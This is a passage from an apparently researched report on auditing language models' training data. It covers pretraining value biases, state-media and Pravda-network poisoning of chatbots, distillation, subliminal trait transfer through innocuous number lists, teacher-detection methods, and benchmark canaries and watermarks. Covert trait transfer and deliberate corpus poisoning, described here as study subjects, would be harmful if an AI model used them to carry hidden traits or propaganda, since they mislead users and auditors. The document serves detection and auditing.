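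Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion words over agency words, but Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33. A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models favoured words about care, and this preference reversed in the negative questions, as it should. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the differences went in the same direction in both kinds of question, so they may have little to do with values.

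#### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 nouns from the lists, and found the same split. It appeared in both the pretrained and assistant versions, so it existed before post-training.

They also searched for the words on which the two assistants differ most, without choosing a list beforehand. The theory of preference training allows one to treat any two models as if one were the result of training the other with some reward. Up to a constant, that implied reward for an answer is proportional to log q − log p, where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give it. Used alone, this formula gives large scores to nonsense that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average probability:

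score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 50% of the time. The score is ½ × 0.55 × 2.30 = 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger log difference, 6.9, but scores only about 0.000003.

Of the more than 85,000 tokens in both vocabularies, "Freedom" scored highest, meaning it was the most typical of Llama. "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

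#### Training on identical preferences

The reward models in the first experiment came from different developers, who may have used different preference data. So Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in how the two ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start and narrowed only during the first third of training.

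In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs didn't close their gap with either of the other two. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

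This is strong evidence that the difference arose in pretraining. The pretrained models already had it, and the preference data was identical, so that data can't have caused it. The experiments used mostly one-word answers and two small base models, but larger released models show the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be specific to those two.

From a difference in values between Llama and Gemma, an outsider can infer that something in their pretraining differed, but almost nothing about the documents. Meta and Google haven't published either corpus. Llama's may contain more business advice and political philosophy, or Gemma's more family blogs, or the two companies may have filtered similar web pages differently. Either company may also have trained its model on text from another model, passing on some of that model's values.

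### Why similar corpora can't be told apart

A model's stance is evidence for one corpus over another only if the two would have led to different stances. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

odds of A over B, given the stance = odds beforehand × P(stance | A) / P(stance | B)

If a model is equally likely to give a left-leaning answer after training on either corpus, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the answer is no evidence of which corpus was used, even if it was measured reliably.

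The political stances of the open corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied come close to this, with an average correlation of 0.96. A little arithmetic shows how much of a problem that is. If one rescales two sets of scores so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then:

average squared difference = 2 × (1 − correlation)

Nobody could work out from these eight policies which corpus Falcon2's developers had used, because the model differs more from its own training data than the corpora typically differ from each other. Falcon2 has a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, the corpus it was trained on, so their stances on a typical policy differ by about 0.49 standard deviations. RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997, which gives a typical difference of √0.006, or about 0.08, roughly a sixth as large. For a pair of corpora with the average correlation, the difference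 is 0.28.

Finished models may be even harder to tell apart than corpora. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the value profiles of leading models cluster tightly around one extreme point, at the most socially approved edge of what people express. It suggests that pretraining text and preference training both push models there. If so, companies with quite different corpora have produced models with nearly the same profile. The MATS researchers found something similar on a small scale when they compared three Llama models fine-tuned on narrow datasets about finance, medicine and sport, all of a kind known to make models misbehave more broadly. The models' value rankings were similar and gave little indication of which subject each was fine-tuned on.

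An outside auditor has a better chance of identifying a model's training data by asking questions on which the possible sources disagree. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* compares Russian and Ukrainian state media, which take opposite positions on Crimea. A model's answer about Crimea, unlike its answer about childcare, could therefore suggest which of the two it was trained on. But many people who never worked for either government have written similar things, so the auditor also needs evidence that links the model to the particular source.

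### Chinese state media in model answers

Waight and colleagues searched for text from Chinese state media in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset made from Common Crawl. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then looked for five-word sequences that these articles shared with the dataset.

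About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news websites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the matching documents.

CulturaX is open, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows whether those companies' corpora contain the same text. Waight and colleagues therefore gave commercial models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state media phrases were, if anything, less predictable, so predictability doesn't explain the result.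 The models had probably seen the wording in training, perhaps from sites that had copied it.

#### Changing the training data

To test how state-controlled news affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained each version on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news matched for topic and date, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked it about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer of a model without the extra Chinese text.

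All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web text answered yes, but the model trained on scripted news answered no and called China's system a form of democracy.

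The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. The articles came at the end of pretraining, when text has more influence, and Llama 2 had probably seen far less other Chinese text than a commercial model has. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't measure how strongly it worked in GPT-4o.

#### One model, two languages

If state media shaped commercial models, its influence should be strongest in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each came from. They found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Other models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed the same tendency,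 including on questions that real users had asked.

The researchers compared models' answers in English and in the local language for 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their language. Where the press is less free, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. Where the press is freest, there was no such difference, or a slight one in the other direction. If the gap arose simply because people write more kindly about their own country in their own language, it would have appeared in both groups. The pattern also didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, in the same languages. When they repeated the test with newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

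The pattern across countries is still a correlation, and developers may have post-trained their models differently in different languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that influence through training data is the only explanation that fits all the studies. That seems right. They have good evidence that state-scripted text was in the training data and a plausible case that it affected the answers, but they have no estimate of how much.

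### Russia's Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They say the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots, and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of cases and gave no answer in 18% (infoDOCKET, 2025). The audit covered 15 false stories.

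Many people call this tactic "LLM grooming", a term that covers two routes. The articles could enter a training corpus and change what a model learns, or a chatbot could find them in a web search while answering. NewsGuard's statement refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests the second. The audit recorded only the answers, so its results can't distinguish between the two.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different numbers. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the claim.

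Alyukov and colleagues blame the models' links to the Pravda network on data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. On a topic like the Armenian laboratories, a search engine may find little except the site that made the claim up. The researchers argue that if the network had broadly manipulated the models, the links should have appeared for broad questions too.

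The new study also criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. These are serious objections to the 33% figure. But the study can't rule out an effect on training data. A link is evidence that a model searched the web, and a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without searching. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims and never linked to Pravda. It may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites or made them up, and the study can't determine which.

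The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 416 answers come from repeating 13 questions. The two explanations are also compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps whether or not it aims at them. Lawfare likewise describes some failures as accidental and others as the result of deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides more direct evidence: it found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, along with further signs that language models had ingested the material. Many developers start from Common Crawl, but they also filter it, so the articles' presence there doesn't establish that any particular model trained on them.

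A model that repeats a Pravda story may have learned it elsewhere. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the Pravda network produces nothing original and copies from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The same sentences therefore exist in other sources, and a model might still repeat the story if every Pravda page were removed from its training corpus.

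The case about Chinese state media is stronger because it has evidence besides the models' opinions. The study found the state media text in an open corpus, showed that closed models could complete its distinctive phrases, and changed a model's answers by training it on the text, with similar news as a control. It interpreted commercial models' answers only after these steps, and it compared each model's answers across languages. NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues both started from the answers of chatbots connected to search engines, so the claims in those answers may not have come from training data.

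Researchers could test the Pravda claims in the same way. They could check whether open-weight models, run without web access, complete phrases found only on Pravda sites. They could also continue pretraining one copy of a model on Pravda articles and another on the state media reports that the network republishes. If both copies changed equally, the network's millions of pages would matter mainly as extra repetitions of Russian state media.

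## Traits learned from another model's outputs

A model can repeat a Pravda story without having trained on the Pravda network or Russian state media, because its developer may have trained it on the answers of a model that did. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Text that a model generates for training is called synthetic data. The student usually learns only from the teacher's text, but a developer who has access to the teacher's token probabilities can train the student to match those too.

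The influence runs along a chain:

source text → teacher → synthetic data → student

If the teacher's corpus included a medical textbook, the teacher's answers would contain facts from the book in different words, and a student trained on those answers would learn the facts. A search of the student's training data for the book would find nothing. The student can also learn opinions, turns of phrase and benchmark answers this way, with the benchmark answers usually appearing as soft contamination.

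Distillation makes a model's knowledge weaker evidence of which documents it was trained on. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's corpus included a certain book. If the model would pass a quiz on the book 90% of the time with the book in its corpus and 10% of the time without it, a pass raises the probability to 90%. But if a teacher model that knows the book wrote some of the training data, a model that never saw the book might pass 60% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability only to 60%.

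Developers sometimes document training on another model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. A Chinese answer from the fine-tuned model may therefore derive from an English web page that only OpenAI collected.

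### Subliminal learning

In those cases, a reader could find the fact or opinion in the synthetic data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. Instruct the teacher to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. Have it continue thousands of short lists of numbers.
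3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student often named the teacher's animal. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Because the student starts with the same weights, training it to write those numbers can also make it more likely to write "owl". In a model with different weights, the same numbers may have no connection with owls.

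The effect depends heavily on the setup. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (standing instructions to the model) as the fine-tuning, and in 13% without a system prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they attributed it to LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training only a small adapter.

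Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected that conclusion by choosing the best learning rate for each adapter size. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model told to love cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. More complicated traits are harder to pass on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked in only one of four models, and failed to transfer the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

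Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of student models and found some transfer. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference for that animal.

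| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37 | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14 | 2.5 |

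Traits can transfer between models that don't share a base model, but the effect is usually tiny. The models tested were small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. Transfer was more consistent when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities, which customers of a commercial model usually can't see in full.

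Skills can pass between models as well. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, fine-tuned a Qwen teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer ordinary questions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When the researchers restricted training to certain parts of both models, the student reached 59.8%. A benchmark score can therefore rise even if the student's new training data contains no example of the task. But the student could already count letters to some extent. An entirely new skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, did not transfer through text alone, and the researchers had to use the teacher's probabilities.

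Subliminal learning is most likely to matter when a developer uses one of its own models to write training data for a closely related model. If a company distills a rival's model into its own, the two models probably have different weights, so opinions and skills are more likely to pass through the visible content of the text.

### Identifying the teacher

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five possible teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher from its writing. Similarity in wording was almost useless (the average AUC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). Patterns of grammar, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and two nouns, worked better. A classifier using these patterns picked the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

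Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier model from the same family. For each candidate teacher k, they collect its answers to a set of public prompts and compute:

gain(k) = average log p(answers of k | student) − average log p(answers of k | earlier model)

The best match is the teacher whose answers show the largest gain in average log-probability per token from the earlier model to the student. Suppose the earlier model gives teacher A's answers −0.7 and teacher B's −1.2, while the student gives them −0.6 and −0.8. The gains are 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, so B is the better match. The student gives A's answers a higher log-probability than B's because they were already easier for the earlier model to predict.

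This method picked the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves. Without the earlier model, log-probability identified the teacher for 29% of the students trained on Llama's outputs and for none of those trained on outputs from Qwen or GPT-OSS. The method suits open-weight families with several releases because the auditor needs token probabilities from both the student and the earlier model. The auditor needs only text from the candidate teachers.

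These were simple cases, with one teacher and distillation as the last stage of training. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the method's best match was DeepSeek R1. This is some evidence that QwQ-32B was distilled from R1, but both models may instead have learned from the same third model.

### Favourite phrases and mistaken names

In a widely reported comparison from 2025, Sam Paech, who maintains the benchmark EQ-Bench, found that the wording of DeepSeek's updated R1 resembled that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Paech suggested that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's for its synthetic data. The comparison used a tool Paech had built, which collects creative writing from many models and records the words and phrases each one uses unusually often. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (2025) explains that the tool then feeds these profiles into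 bioinformatics software, which arranges the models in a family tree.

The resemblance has other possible explanations. DeepSeek could have picked up Gemini's phrases from an ordinary web crawl, since the web now contains a lot of chatbot writing, or from a public dataset that someone else had made with Gemini. The two companies may also have used similar documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and a fine-tuned version of it. A family tree also places every model next to another, even if the model whose outputs it was trained on isn't in the collection. Paech's comparison was a good reason to investigate, but it was weak evidence that DeepSeek had used Gemini directly.

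Models sometimes identify themselves as another company's product. DeepSeek V3 appeared to identify itself as ChatGPT in December 2024, and many people took this as a sign of distillation, meaning that it had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Such training could cause this, but so could web text. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online, and in these the assistant usually calls itself "ChatGPT" when asked which AI it is. A model trained to predict web text may give the same answer unless post-training teaches it another name.

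A model's ability to name itself correctly is no evidence against distillation, because its developer can replace the teacher's name throughout the synthetic data or set the student's name in a system prompt. If a model calls itself ChatGPT, an auditor could better judge whether this suggests distillation by checking how often open-data models of the same age, trained on similar web crawls but without chatbot outputs from a teacher, do the same.

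### Descent and the order of training data

A developer can also build on another company's model directly, by downloading the weights and continuing to train them. Kuditipudi and colleagues test for this kind of descent using the order in which the original model saw its training texts. Models remember recent texts slightly better than earlier ones, and traces of the order survive fine-tuning. The test has three steps:

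1. Take a random sample of texts from the original model's corpus and note each text's position t in the training order.
2. Compute the log-probability that the suspect model gives each text x, and subtract the log-probability from an unrelated reference model. This corrects for some texts being easier to predict.
3. Calculate the rank correlation ρ between these differences and the positions:

ρ = corr(log p_suspect(x) − log p_reference(x), t)

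Developers normally shuffle their data, so a model trained independently should not favour the later texts. As with the test that shuffles a benchmark's questions, this shuffling gives an exact p-value without a reference set of unseen text, so distribution shift can't cause a false alarm. The correlations are small, between about 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can use many texts. A correlation of ρ over n texts is roughly ρ√n standard errors from zero, so a correlation of 0.01 over a million texts is about ten standard errors away.

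Kuditipudi and colleagues ran this test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. They also found an apparent error in the documentation of Pythia, an open-data model. One version that was supposed to have trained on a corpus without duplicates had almost certainly trained on the original corpus instead.

To run the test, an auditor needs the order of the original model's training data, which only the developer has for most open-weight models. Only Meta could test a suspected copy of Llama, for example. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test works best with the suspect model's token probabilities, though the researchers could also estimate them from its text replies. If the auditor can't query the model and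 has only text it wrote, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the auditor has to retrain copies of the original model on reshuffled data.

All these suspect models started from the original weights. A student that learned only from a teacher's outputs might show little or no trace of the teacher's training order, so a high p-value doesn't rule out distillation.

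### The allegations against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and describes a grey market of intermediaries that helped them get around regional restrictions.

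The advisory alleges that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 to make its own models better at software engineering. It also says that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. If that worked, the outputs might have carried MiniMax's name, and a model trained on them wouldn't call itself Claude.

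The agencies' account of DeepSeek cites only DeepSeek's own technical report, and only for the $5.6 million training cost, which the agencies call misleading. Some of the account's dates are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025 and could have contributed only to later versions. The list also includes previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits Paech's suggestion, but it includes several GPT models too, which doesn't fit a complete switch away from OpenAI.

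Some evidence comes from the targeted companies. Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million conversations with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to the entry in *'DeepSeek' directory*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Account records can show that someone collected a model's outputs, but not which model they later trained on them. The papers that Reuters found do show training on the outputs of American models, including work by Alibaba's researchers with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but on a far smaller scale than the advisory alleges.

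China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote the ministry's spokesperson as calling distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accusing Washington of a double standard. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory provided no evidence. In its reply, the ministry defended distillation in general but didn't address the specific claims about fake accounts and intermediaries.

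Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private talks in July. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, they defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, without making concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published figures can't resolve this disagreement because they count accounts, conversations and tokens, and don't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have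 been without distillation.

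## Marking test data in advance so that its use can be detected

The methods described so far work on text whose authors did not plan to trace it, which is why ordinary membership inference has no known false positive rate. The developer of a new benchmark can avoid this problem by making a random choice before publication and recording it. If a model's behavior later reflects that choice, the developer can calculate how likely that was to happen by chance.

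### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularized the idea in 2022. The same string of hexadecimal digits was meant to appear in every task and in any text discussing the benchmark.

Several models can nevertheless write the string out, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model has practically no chance of guessing the string, so these models must have seen it in training unless they looked it up. One tester had to switch websites because Meta's own chatbot searched the web for the answer. Failure to recite the string is weaker evidence that a model didn't see it in training. GPT-4o mini, for example, seemed not to recognize the name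 "BIG-BENCH", but recognized the benchmark once the tester wrote "BIG-bench".

A model can recite the string without having seen the test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation and in other benchmarks, which include it in their own longer strings so that a filter for the original would catch their files too. Recitation does show that the developer failed to remove every document containing the string, which would have been the simplest way to exclude the benchmark.

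A developer may have left the string in on purpose. A Google employee says the company filters its training data by searching for the benchmark questions themselves, and considers this the stronger method because it also catches questions quoted on pages without the string. That is a fair point, but matching misses some questions too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the training data for eight-token sequences from benchmark questions. The team acknowledges that this search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. It covered 208 benchmarks, but the team removed the matches for only the 18 on which it reports results. A filter for canary strings doesn't require a list of benchmarks, and a developer can use both methods.

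### Random twins

A string shared by many files is useful for filtering but says little about any one document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, describe a test that does better:

1. Write several equivalent versions of a document. They could be copies of a news article that differ only in a nine-digit identifier, or copies of a test question with different names and numbers.
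2. Publish one version, chosen at random, and keep the others private.
3. When a new model comes out, compute its loss on every version and rank them from lowest to highest.
4. Conclude that the model trained on the document if the published version is among the first k.

If the model never saw the published version, its ranking has no connection with the author's random choice. The published version is then equally likely to land in any position, so with n versions:

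false positive rate ≤ k / n

With ten versions of a document, the published one ranks first one time in ten even if the model never saw it, so a single first place is weak evidence. If an author tests five documents this way, the probability that all five published versions rank first by chance is (1/10)⁵, or one in 100,000. Less complete results can also be evidence, since at least four of the five would rank first by chance about once in 2,200 tries, and at least three about once in 117.

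Some versions may be easier to predict than others, but this doesn't bias the test, because the author was no more likely to publish an easy version than a hard one. The auditor therefore doesn't need a reference set from another source. Privacy researchers often express the same kind of ranking as a number called exposure. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023), a canary that ranks first among n withheld references has an exposure of log₂ n, so ranking first among 1,024 gives an exposure of 10.

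The calculation assumes that the author chooses at random, separately for each document, and keeps the other versions private. It also assumes that publishing the document doesn't change the rest of the training data, which is the hardest condition to meet for anything famous. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because Wikipedia contains so much about Harry Potter. They therefore recommend a mark that nobody would repeat, such as a random string hidden in a web page's code.

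This last assumption matters less for benchmarks. If someone copies a marked question to a forum and the model learns it there, the model has still trained on a test question, which is what a reader of its score wants to know.

Outsiders also have to trust the author, who could write clumsy alternatives after the model's release so that the published version ranks first. Depositing all the versions with a third party before publication would prevent this.

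### Watermarked questions

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, developed a version of this idea for whole benchmarks. A language model rewrites each question several times, each time with a different watermark, which is a slight bias in the choice of words. At every step, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software makes the green ones more likely. The author publishes one rewritten version of the benchmark and keeps the others. To test a model, an auditor computes for each question:

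d = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

A t-test then checks whether the average d is below zero, meaning that the model finds the published wording more predictable.

Rastogi and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four watermarked benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. All four p-values were 0.0007 or lower, although membership attacks on single questions did no better than guessing. For questions from the same benchmarks that they had left out of training, the p-values were at least 0.15. The private versions also have to be rewrites, because a classifier that only counted words could usually distinguish original questions from rewritten ones, but not rewrites made with different keys from each other.

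STAMP's p-values can be too low, however. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) applied STAMP to models that had never seen the marked questions, drawing new keys 1,000 times. The false-alarm rate reached 15.8% on MMLU at a threshold that should give 5%. This happens because each draw of keys applies to the whole benchmark. If the published key happens to favour slightly more predictable words, many questions shift in the same direction, but the t-test treats each question as separate evidence. Choosing the published version separately for each question, as in the random-twin design, should fix this.

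Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, look for the watermark in the model's predictions. They give the model the marked questions and count how often its most likely next token is green, which should happen about half the time if the model was not trained on those questions. They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, inserting three benchmarks into the training data a known number of times.

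| Times inserted | ARC-Easy: p-value | ARC-Easy: score gain (points) | ARC-Challenge: p-value | ARC-Challenge: score gain (points) | MMLU subset: p-value | MMLU subset: score gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – | 0.13 | – |
| 4 | 0.001 | 4.3 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 0.000002 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 0.000003 | 9.5 | 0.00003 | 9.9 | Below 10⁻¹² | 10.2 |

The test gives the strongest evidence when exposure has raised the score a lot, which is when detection matters most. It performed worst on ARC-Challenge, which has the least text of the three benchmarks.

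#### Marks that show up in ordinary answers

Both of these tests need more than a model's ordinary replies, so outsiders can't run them on most closed models. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a mark that an auditor can detect from generated text. They draw 250 random pairs of common words from the benchmark and edit the questions so that the words in each pair occur together more often. For example, they added the words "people" and "planet" to a question about protecting animals' habitats. The auditor asks the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and checks whether the secret pairs occur together more often than other pairs do. With a 5% threshold, the test detected the mark in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs.

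When marked questions made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning text, the median p-value was still below 0.05 for all four models tested. At 0.7%, it was below 0.05 only for the two larger models. A benchmark makes up a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus, and Huang and colleagues haven't tested the method on pretraining.

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plants wrong answers instead. It adds one of several odd phrases, such as "Trust your intuition", to some of the questions. Each phrase has its own randomly chosen letter, which the answer key gives for every question with that phrase. With ten options, a model that never saw the key has a one in ten chance of favouring the planted letter for any given phrase. After one pass of fine-tuning on marked questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, all five models tested favoured the planted letter for at least seven of eight phrases.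 A clean model would do that about seven times in 10 million. Before the fine-tuning, none of the models matched on more than one phrase. This is strong evidence from the models' text output alone, but a developer who notices the recurring phrases can delete those questions and train on the rest.

Marking can also damage a test. Huang and colleagues had a language model compare the original and marked versions of MMLU questions. It classified the correct answer as unchanged in 96% of the questions with the team's light edits, but in only 82% of those rewritten with a watermark like STAMP's. The rewriting model was small, and a better one would probably make fewer mistakes. Rastogi and colleagues used a larger model for rewriting, and the five models they tested kept the same ranking on all four watermarked benchmarks.

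### How developers can remove the marks

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mark for books and other long texts. The owner inserts made-up passages, called traps, and later checks whether a model assigns them a higher probability than similar passages that were never published. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, long traps repeated many times were detected with an AUC of 0.75. Meeus and colleagues call this reliable, but an owner would still need to pool the results of many traps.

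Repetition makes traps detectable, but developers routinely delete repeated passages from their corpora, which can remove the traps by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from one another, but notes that a developer looking for traps could still remove them.

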